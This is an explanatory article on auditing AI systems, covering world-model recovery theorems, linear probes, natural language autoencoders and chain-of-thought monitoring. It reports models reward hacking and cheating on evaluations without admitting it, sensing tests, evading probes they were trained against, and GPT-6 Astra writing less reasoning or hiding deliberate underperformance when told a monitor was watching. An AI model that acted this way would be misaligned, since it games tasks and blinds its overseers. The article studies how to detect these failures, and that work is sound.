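Under these assumptions, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and at most 0.01 at depth 5,001. If the agent achieves only half of the best possible success rate, the error at depth 51 is at most about 0.14. So an agent that maintains even mediocre performance on very long goals must have learned a lot about its environment.

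The procedure works by making the agent bet on how the world behaves. Imagine a robot with a door that is either open or shut, and two actions, "push" and "close". Pushing the shut door opens it with probability 0.7, which the auditor doesn't know. Closing the open door always works, and pushing it when it is already open does nothing. The auditor starts with the door open and gives the robot a choice of two ways to succeed:

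- begin with "close", and then have at most k of the next ten pushes on the shut door succeed;
- begin with "push", and then have more than k of those ten pushes succeed.

The robot can't control how many pushes succeed. All it can do is choose the likelier outcome, and its first action reveals which one it chose. The auditor repeats the question for different values of k:

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
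|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Push |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Push |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Close |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Close |

A competent robot switches from "push" to "close" at k = 7, and the auditor divides 7 by 10 to estimate the probability as 0.7. The estimate is exactly right partly by luck, since any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch. More pushes would narrow that range. The robot can also be imperfect. With δ = 0.2, its chance of success must be at least 80% of the best available, so at k = 6 it needs at least 52%. The wrong bet has only a 35% chance, so the robot still has to begin with "push".

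The auditor needs a separate series of questions for each transition. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has up to 2,000 transition probabilities, although many may be zero. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on an environment of this size. Their agents violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

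The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent can be perfect at every one-step goal, yet an observer can learn nothing useful about the probabilities from its choices. To pick the action most likely to open a door, the agent only has to know which action is best, not how often that action works.

The auditor recovers the rules of the environment, such as how often a push opens the door, but not the robot's current estimate of whether the door is open, so the result is also not a readout in the usual sense. The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain information about these rules, in whatever form the agent stores it, but not that the agent uses the rules to plan.

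### When the agent cannot see everything, or is not good enough

Real machines rarely see the full state of their surroundings, and many choose their actions partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. The estimate still becomes exact as the goals get longer, but the agent's failure rate must now be below one half. Otherwise the agent could meet the requirement by answering every question with a coin toss, and the auditor would learn nothing from its answers.

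The extension to partial observability holds even if every state looks identical to the agent. In the proof, after making its first choice, the agent can succeed just as often by moving at random, because it has unlimited time and the goals depend on what happens, not on what the agent sees. It could achieve a goal without detecting it. But it still needs the correct probabilities to make the right first choice. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to the agent's observations, an agent could be perfect without knowing the underlying world. An auditor applying the theorem to a robot with poor sensors would therefore need to set goals in terms of the true state and have some way of checking that state.

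A bigger difficulty is that real agents are good at some things and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) proves that for a broad class of imperfect agents, no upper limit on the failure rate below 100% holds for goals of every depth. It also proves that where an agent falls short on the goals tested, its behaviour may fit more than one world model. For any such set of goals, there is a different world in which the same behaviour would count as competent.

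The robot and the door show why. Suppose the robot switches from "push" to "close" at k = 4 instead of 7, which would be right if pushing opened the door 40% of the time. The robot may have learned the wrong probability and be betting sensibly on it, or it may have learned the right probability and be betting badly. Its answers to these questions fit both explanations.

Lu and colleagues offer a partial solution by certifying one transition at a time. They ask the agent questions that depend only on that transition and check whether its answers are consistent with the true probability. For transitions that pass, they prove a tighter error bound, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n when the failure rate is very small. In one comparison at depth 100, their bound was 0.67%, against 5.31% for the earlier theorem. In a maze with 625 states, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door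 when both tasks depended on certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when similar tasks depended on transitions that had failed certification.

However, the auditor needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to carry out the test. This requirement is reasonable for a door that engineers can push a thousand times in a laboratory. Certification can therefore check what an agent has learned about familiar events, but the auditor cannot use it to learn about parts of the world that nobody has measured.

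### Why one good frame is not enough

None of this shows whether an imagined future that looks right will stay right. *RolloutFaith* tests this by correcting a world model's internal state once and then letting the model continue alone. Yao and colleagues tested three world models that carry information forward in different ways. DIAMOND generates each image from the previous four, DreamerV3 keeps a compact memory, and STORM keeps a history of latent states. They tested each model on Crafter (a survival game on a grid of tiles), Cartpole (a pole on a moving cart) and CoinRun (a platform game).

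In each trial, the world model is given some real frames and predicts four more. It is edited once while it produces the next frame, then predicts another eight without further edits. An unedited copy runs with the same real frames, actions and random numbers, so any difference between the two comes from the edit. The researchers compare both with what really happened, using a score from 0 to 100 for each task. Each of the 229 test events runs with three sets of random numbers on each of the three models.

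They used two types of edit. In the reference edit, they replaced part of the internal state with the values that the same model computes when it has access to the real observation. This shows roughly how much a good correction could achieve. They also tried ten editing methods that have to estimate the correction from training examples. Some reuse the weights of a probe, some apply an average of past corrections, and some are small networks that learn what to change. This table gives the average gain over the untouched copy, in points:

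| World model and task | Reference edit: edited frame | Reference edit: next eight frames | Best of the ten methods: next eight frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 0.32 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 2.25 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 3.22 |
| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
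| STORM, Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 2.06 |
| STORM, Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 0.44 |

The reference edit helped later frames in all nine combinations, and it beat the best of the ten methods in eight. Many of the ten methods' gains were too small to distinguish from zero. In 68 of 90 cases, the methods did worse on new episodes than on the ones used to tune them, and in 25 a gain turned into a loss.

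The failed edits sometimes changed the state in a useful direction but by too little, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Yet the reference edit shows that the same part of the state did affect later predictions. So when an observer edits part of the state to test whether the machine uses it, and the edit has no effect, the observer can't conclude that the machine ignores that part, because the edit may have been poor.

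One example from STORM on CoinRun shows how misleading a single frame can be. Terrain accuracy measures how well the predicted frame separates solid platforms from empty space. The reference edit raised it from 72.2% to 96.4%, but eight steps later it had fallen to 70.0%, compared with 61.3% in the untouched copy. The researchers chose this case because it shows a clear repair followed by a decline. Its immediate gain of about 24 points is far above the average of 6.17 for STORM on CoinRun.

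To judge the correction, an observer needs several frames and an unedited rollout for comparison. The edited frame alone would show that the world model had the terrain almost exactly right, so the observer might trust the rest of the rollout even though it was getting worse. The last frame alone might suggest that the correction had failed, because its 70.0% accuracy is lower than the accuracy before the edit, but the correction was still raising accuracy by nearly nine points.

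The first frame can also make a correction look less useful than it is. On Cartpole with DIAMOND, the reference edit gained 5.97 points in the edited frame and 12.71 points eight steps later. The researchers also trained one editor to improve the four frames after the edit instead of the edited frame. In the same setting, it gained only 0.34 points at first but averaged 3.24 over the next eight frames.

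Predicted video can also move smoothly and still be wrong. On the CoinRun levels the researchers used for development, the camera in DIAMOND's predicted video drifted, and the predictions were on average less accurate than repeating the last real frame. An observer can catch such errors by comparing predictions with later camera images, as Cicerobot does, but by then the machine may already have acted.

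To find what carries a correction forward, the researchers restored one part of the edited state to its original value and checked whether the later benefit disappeared. In DIAMOND, most of the benefit came through the newest image, which an observer can see, but in DreamerV3 it came through the memory h. In one Cartpole test, an edit gained 4.95 points over later frames. Restoring the memory removed 4.68 of those points, while restoring the snapshot z removed only 0.18. Two DreamerV3 states could therefore produce similar pictures now but lead to different futures if they differ in h, which the current picture may barely show.

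## What can be read from a language model's internal activity while it works?

Language models have no equivalent of the Sokoban board, whose layout helped researchers find the agent's plan. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a stack of layers repeatedly updates a long list of numbers, called activations. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, studied Google's Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 62 layers with 5,376 activations each, or more than 333,000 per token. Anyone who runs such a model can record its activations while it works. Finding out what they mean is harder, and the starting method that needs the least computation is a linear probe.

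### A probe with three numbers

A linear probe tests for one property by measuring how far an activation lies in a particular direction. Suppose a model had only three numbers per token, and researchers wanted to detect cheating on programming tasks. They record the numbers in two runs in which the model cheats and two in which it doesn't:

| Run | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
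| Cheating | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Cheating | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Honest | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Honest | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The cheating runs average (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) and the honest runs average (0.2, 0.2, 0.3). Subtracting the honest average from the cheating average gives (0.6, 0, 0.2), the direction from honest to cheating. To score a new activation, the researchers multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and add the results. For example, (0.7, 0.9, 0.4) scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50.

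On the same scale, the average cheating run scores 0.58 and the average honest run 0.18. If the researchers set the alarm threshold halfway between, at 0.38, the new activation triggers it. Its large second number doesn't affect the score, because that number had the same average in both groups.

Real probes work in the same way, with thousands of numbers and many more examples. Some use this difference between averages, and others use logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until they separate the two groups as well as possible. The blog Astral Codex Ten calls linear probes the "dumbest possible technique" for reading a model, but also describes them as widely relied on in the field. They add little computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway, whereas having a second language model of similar size read every exchange could double the computation.

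Companies already use probes. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of papers from January 2026, describes probes at Anthropic that look for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and probes at Google DeepMind that look for requests about cyberattacks. Both are meant to catch people misusing a model, rather than a model misbehaving by itself. OpenAI also uses probes to monitor its own models' behaviour, as the first layer of a larger system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

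### What a score does and does not mean

The score of 0.50 means that, in this one direction, the activation looks more like the cheating examples than the honest ones. It is not a 50% chance of cheating. Any other difference between the two groups also affects the direction, so if the cheating runs happened to be longer, the probe would partly measure length.

Kumar found a clear case of this. The Gemma models answered 1,000 factual questions, both under instructions to be honest and under instructions to give false answers. Kumar then tested whether probes could use the activations at the end of each answer to tell the two conditions apart. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest examples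 higher than deceptive ones.

The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on every size of model. But in 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had given the correct answer despite its instructions, and the probes did just as well on these. On the largest model, AUROC was 1.000 for the actual lies and 0.998 for the correct answers. So the probes had learned to detect an instruction to lie, or perhaps an intention to lie, rather than whether the answer was false. Someone who used them to find false answers would often flag correct ones.

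A low AUROC is also easy to misread. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes two probes that were both perfect on examples held out of training, in which the model complied with its instructions. On the same set of new trials, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The first score alone might suggest that the model had learned to hide what it knew, but the second shows that a linear probe could still read the information.

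Two probes can agree on every training example and later diverge if the properties they track always occur together in those examples. For instance, if the model gives the true answer in every training example, a probe that tracks the truth and a probe that tracks the model's answer will get the same scores. Their scores will differ only when the model gives a false answer.

A probe might also just pick up evidence already visible in the text, in which case an auditor could read the text instead. *Rogue AI Agents* raises this possibility about probes for risky actions by agents. It doesn't seem to explain Kumar's results, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored only about 0.55 on the two smaller models. But other work that Kumar cites found that methods with access to activations had only a modest advantage over text-only classifiers, so how much a probe adds probably depends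 on the task.

### Goodfire's probes for cheating

The most ambitious recent claims for probes come from Goodfire, a company that sells tools for understanding the insides of neural networks. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) studies cases in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as stealing the answer key. It reports that three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, did this in 50–96% of runs on three common tests for agents. Goodfire's description of reward hacking includes copying a solution from memory despite instructions to solve the problem independently, reasoning about hidden tests, and recognising that a task is an evaluation. Not everyone would count recognising an evaluation as cheating, so the high rates may partly reflect a broad definition.

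The researchers made simple artificial code examples and found a direction by subtracting averages, as in the three-number example. They then searched internet text for the passages that produced the strongest signal. One was about manufacturers who design processors to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Another was about a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back, and cheated by hiding information in the maps. Neither passage resembles the code examples, which is good evidence that the direction represents something like "gaming a measure" rather than a quirk of the code.

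However, these passages are about cheating, and a model isn't cheating when it reads them. A monitor based on this direction might therefore also react when an agent reads a warning against shortcuts, or considers a shortcut and rejects it. The same problem applied to the consequence engine, which simulates harm in order to avoid it. Astral Codex Ten describes an example from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview. When researchers blocked internal signals for "security risk" and "unsafe code", the model behaved more aggressively, apparently because it had been using those signals to hold back.

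Goodfire says that its probes detect the signal "quite effectively", catch cases that a language model reading the chain of thought misses, and work well beyond their training data. It suggests using them to pause a run when a hack is under way, or to find impossible tasks that encourage cheating. But an auditor needs to know how often the probes flag runs without cheating, because where most runs involve cheating, even a monitor that flags everything will be right most of the time.

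The company also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Anthropic has backed Goodfire and that OpenAI considered buying it.

### Do probes work in new situations?

Critics point out that probes can do badly outside the conditions they were trained in. Kumar had the Gemma models answer in eight unusual styles, including those of a pirate, a poet and a robot. Probes trained only on ordinary answers did much worse on these styles, and on the largest model they fell to chance.

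They also transferred badly between kinds of deception. Kumar compared false answers given on instruction, deception by a character in a role-play, and statements that contradict the model's own estimated belief. For the largest model, the AUROC figures were:

| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed false answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
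| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe detects its own kind of deception almost perfectly. On the other kinds, only one of the six results is clearly better than guessing, and two are far worse than guessing. Reading from a different layer did not fix this. These models seem to have no single direction for deception, so a probe that finds one kind can miss another completely.

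The main reply is that the training data were too narrow. When Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training examples, the probes averaged 0.979 to 0.983 on the other four styles, which were not in the training data, so the activations must already have contained the information. This is convincing for changes of style, but it doesn't show that more varied training examples would also make probes work across kinds of deception.

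For that problem, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) recommends using different probes for different threats. The best single probe improved detection by 0.032 on a similar scale, while matching probes to types of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger figure comes from picking the best match after seeing the results. The paper's experiments on synthetic data suggest that auditors could achieve this improvement in advance if they knew the type of deception, but they often won't.

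In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) prompted a model to take on contrasting characters, used the differences to find a small set of directions related to deception and flattery, and trained probes on those directions alone. Across ten datasets, these probes generalised better than probes trained on the raw activations.

Most of this evidence concerns models that deceive because someone told them to. Kumar notes that it is still unknown whether the results carry over to models that deceive for reasons of their own, the kind an auditor would most want to detect.

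Training can also create a new situation for a probe, because it changes the model that the probe reads. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers they were not supposed to open. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time. In November 2026 the company announced that it could sharply reduce such cheating by using a probe's signal as part of the reward, although it had tested this only on models about 1/300th the size of the largest ones.

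A model trained against a probe may learn to avoid the probe and keep cheating. Astral Codex Ten explains that the model can store the penalised concept in another direction. Kumar describes an earlier experiment in which such training reduced a probe's scores to chance while the model continued to deceive. But the experimenters checked only the probe they had trained against, so a new probe might still have found the deception.

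### Turning an activation into sentences

A probe can find only what researchers choose to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, that describes an activation in ordinary language without researchers having to pose a question first.

It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, gets only the description and tries to produce the original activation from it. If its attempt is ĥ, the error is the squared distance between the two:

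error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Training adjusts both copies to reduce this error, so the reconstructor learns to guess better and the verbaliser learns to write descriptions that lead to better guesses. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the average error divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. Always guessing the mean activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

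This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. An untrained verbaliser produces nonsense, so the researchers first trained it on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" while reading a passage, using a prompt that they say "deliberately leads the witness". This first step gets the score to about 0.3 or 0.4 before the main training starts. The descriptions also inherit some of Opus 4.5's assumptions about what goes on inside a language model, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

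The two copies could have developed a private code. To check, the researchers reordered the points in the descriptions, paraphrased them, or translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information the reconstructor uses seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### What the descriptions revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in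 the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. This is strong confirmation because the faulty data exist independently of the descriptions.

In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a rigged calculation tool that returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and had relied on its own answer. They also referred to deception, but only when the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. A separate technique, which traces how internal features influence an output, confirmed that the model's earlier answer had outweighed the tool's.

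The researchers also edited descriptions, much as others had edited the Sokoban agent's plan, to test whether the described content affected the model's behaviour. In one test, the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. The edit added no reference to odd numbers, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward. But the effect was fragile, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public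 interface.

### Unspoken suspicions of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model can tell that it is being tested, because it may behave differently elsewhere. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer in one run, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

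To find out how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each of many transcripts and had a language model judge whether the description for each token referred to a test. They counted a transcript as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions did. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of test awareness in 16% of runs on a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, and under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

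Because nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, the researchers changed things that ought to raise or lower its suspicion. When they added activations associated with being tested, the measure rose on all six tests they tried, and when they subtracted them, it fell. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests, the measure fell or stayed the same, although some of the changes were too small to distinguish from noise. These results make it likely that the measure tracks something real.

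It is still only a relative measure, because the rule of counting a transcript if any of 50 sampled tokens qualifies is arbitrary, and sampling 100 would give higher percentages. The method can also miss awareness that the model states outright. In the blackmail test, the model said it suspected a test more often than the descriptions mentioned it, and even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a statement often left it out. The absence of something from a description is therefore weak evidence that the model has not represented it.

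Linear probes give similar results. Astral Codex Ten reports that Anthropic used one on Claude Mythos Preview and found test awareness in 8–17% of cases. Suppressing this awareness led to modest increases in some kinds of bad behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse. The full effect could be larger, since nobody knows how much of the awareness the researchers managed to suppress.

### Good reconstruction, false sentences

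The descriptions often contain false claims, such as that a text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it didn't. These errors are easy to catch because the researchers have the original text, but the same method produces claims about the model's reasoning, which nobody can check against a text.

Training doesn't remove the errors because it rewards the description as a whole. Suppose a text is about a Korean dynasty, and the description names a king who doesn't appear in it. The name still points the reconstructor towards Korean royal history, so a false sentence can improve the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found evidence of this when they deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims on a related subject harmed it more than deleting irrelevant ones. Reconstruction also improved during training,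 while the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

The researchers also looked for signs that a claim is reliable. Claims about the general theme of a text were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true than ones that appeared once. The deletion test was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. All of these results are about claims the researchers could check against the text. It is unknown whether they also hold for claims about the model's reasoning, so it is important to confirm those claims by other means, as in the Russian case.

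### The auditing game

The researchers also tested whether the method helps an auditor find a hidden motive. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the target, and succeeded if it discovered that the target was exploiting known flaws in reward models.

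Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with the autoencoder won 12–15% of the time and agents with other tools won less than 3%. Even with the autoencoder, most attempts failed, on a model that researchers had deliberately given a motive to find. The autoencoder mainly helped agents see what the model's odd behaviours had in common, and didn't help them find significantly more of those behaviours. When agents could search the documents used in the first stage of training, they did well by searching alone, and the autoencoder added nothing.

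Two details of the design may have helped the autoencoder. The researchers changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it. The verbaliser also started as a copy of the target, so it had already been trained on the fictional paper. When a description mentions the Oxford study, some of that information may come from what the verbaliser learned in training rather than from the activation. The description would still help an auditor find the motive, but it would reflect less faithfully what the target was computing at that moment.

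The choice of layer also mattered. The successful autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the model. Explanations from one that read a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but did not mention reward models, so an auditor relying on them would have learned about the chocolate bias but not the reason for it.

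## Does a language model's written reasoning show how it reaches its actions?

Probes and autoencoders require access to a model's activations and some way to translate them, but anyone who can see a model's chain of thought can read it, because it is already in words. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical monitoring arrangement, in which one advanced model reviews another's actions and the text it uses to plan them.

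A language model produces its written reasoning in the same way as everything else it writes. The reasoning may therefore record how the model reached an action, or it may be a plausible account that had little to do with how the model reached it. Which is more likely depends largely on whether the model needed to write out the reasoning to reach the action.

### Why a model may need to write things down

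A standard language model produces each token by passing its input once through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can build only on what the layers below it have computed, so a single pass allows a limited number of steps in sequence. Suppose a model has to multiply 47 by 86 and find the remainder when the result is divided by 13. If the multiplication takes up most of the layers, too few are left for the division. But if the model writes down 4,042, that number becomes part of its input, and the next pass can use the whole stack to divide it by 13 and find the remainder, 12.

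Someone who reads "4,042" is then reading a number the model depends on. An engineer can test this by changing it to 4,043, which is a multiple of 13, and letting the model continue. If the model now answers 0, it was using the written number. If it still answers 12, it wasn't using the written number, and either had the answer already or worked it out again.

In July 2025, Tomek Korbak and 40 other researchers from the major US AI companies and research institutions argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* for monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. The paper was the first joint statement of the hope that this would work and of how easily it could stop working. Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, takes the number of researchers as a sign of how much they feared losing this form of oversight.

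Korbak and colleagues distinguish reasoning that a model must write to do a task from reasoning that it tends to write because of how developers trained it. An agent that had to plan months of coordinated changes to a company's software in order to steal from it would probably have to write down some of the plan. An agent could delete an inconvenient test without writing any reasoning, so if it did explain the deletion, it would do so only because it tends to. Further training could weaken that tendency, and new designs could reduce the need to write reasoning, so the researchers asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect monitoring.

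### What monitors gain from the text

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) compared leading models and found most of them "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". In some tests, the researchers add something to a task, such as a hint, and a monitor has to tell whether it influenced the model's answer. In others, the monitor has to work out which steps the model took, or whether it cheated in its code. The score, called g-mean², multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

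Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer could therefore get similar ability and better monitoring by replacing a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, though this would take more computation.

Reading a model's written reasoning helps monitors more with some models than with others. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tested whether monitors could catch agents secretly working on a side task. Reading the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 raised the catch rate by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may be because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, but monitors also caught it very often without reading any reasoning, which left less room for improvement.

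The company decides whether outsiders see the full text of a model's reasoning, a summary or nothing. When the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through the customer interface, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

Even the full written reasoning often leaves out misconduct. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, July 2026) reported on Institute tests in which five leading models each went through 475 runs, and all five cheated. They often did not reason about the cheating in writing, and some wrote hardly anything for that step. Others considered whether an action counted as cheating and then went ahead. Deleting a test or looking up an answer takes little planning, so the written reasoning is probably least reliable in these cases.

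### GPT-6 Astra writes less

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its safety testing, says that monitors reading only the model's reasoning did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. Most of the overall gap arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning that often omitted the evidence a monitor needed, and sometimes wrote almost nothing. The gap largely closed in several tests when the researchers compared longer reasoning of similar length.

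In a test with health questions, patients' opinions shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning contained what looked like an independent medical justification. More text does not help a monitor in such a case, because the monitor reads a complete argument that omits the actual influence.

Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol. In the health test, this was a real improvement, because Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's. In another test, Astra scored better only because it was worse at hiding the confidential figures it had leaked.

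The Institute also found that Astra reasons in a compressed style. A reader can generally follow it, but it contains unclear phrases more often than earlier models' reasoning did.

### Can a model change what its reasoning shows?

If a model can shape its written reasoning at will, that reasoning is weaker evidence of how the model reaches its actions. OpenAI calls this ability controllability. To measure it, OpenAI gives a model an ordinary problem along with an instruction about its reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. The full set has more than 13,000 tasks, and the card's figures come from the question-answering ones.

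The ability used to be rare. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a study of 13 earlier models, which followed such instructions in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Because long reasoning is harder to control than short reasoning, OpenAI now compares texts of similar length. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the success rates were:

| Model | Followed the instruction about its reasoning |
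|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. The question was which official had a certain nickname, which a model can recall without working through any steps, so the example does not show that Astra could write about a desk while solving something hard.

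OpenAI tested that separately by giving Astra difficult maths problems to solve in secret during programming work. Astra needs at least 1,000 tokens to solve problems of this kind. It solved them, but a monitor that was looking for irrelevant maths, and could see both Astra's reasoning and its actions, detected this every time. This supports Korbak and colleagues' distinction, because Astra could not hide the purpose of the text when it needed that text to solve the problems.

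Astra also wrote less reasoning when it was told that a monitor was reading it. After its models hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI set up a honeypot, a planted system that an agent is not supposed to attack. Astra rarely attacks the honeypot unprompted, so the researchers told it to. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack when the researchers didn't mention monitoring. They then told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking it to evade the monitor. Astra wrote substantially less, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only commands to tools and no written reasoning. A monitor that also saw the commands still caught every attack.

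Mentioning a monitor did not always have this effect. In another test, OpenAI told models to deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge. Monitors caught Astra about as often when it was told about the monitoring as when it wasn't. But when OpenAI also told the models to conceal what they were doing, a monitor reading the reasoning caught Astra in fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. Seeing the model's actions helps little here, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like a mistake.

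OpenAI does not yet know why controllability rose during reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good results. The company is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning text itself. Guan and colleagues found in 2025 that this stage did not materially reduce monitorability, but given the rise in controllability, that may not hold for newer models.

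### Reasoning that stays inside the network

The more a model can do in one pass, the less it needs to write down, and designers can increase what it does in a pass without adding layers. In a looped design, a block of layers passes its output back to its own input several times before the model produces a token. Suppose a model has 60 layers and runs the middle 40 four times instead of once. Each pass then has 180 steps instead of 60. In the earlier sum, the number 4,042 could be computed in the loop and used in the division without appearing as text. The model would still write, but less of its work would have to appear in what it wrote. An auditor would have to look for the number in the activations instead.

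Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra has such a design, known as recurrent depth. Two public statements from OpenAI are much vaguer and do not confirm it. In the card's chapter on monitorability, the company says only that it is quite confident that architectural changes do not explain the rise in controllability. It does not say what those changes were, if there were any, or whether they explain Astra's greater ability to work without writing, which is where a loop should matter most. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that, on the day The Information published a report about Astra, OpenAI promised "additional chain-of-thought monitoring" but gave no details.

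The AI Security Institute measures how well models can reason without written working. It gives them competition maths problems to answer in a single pass and estimates how long a strong student would need for each one. It then reports the student time for problems that the model gets right about half the time. In the September card, this was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol.

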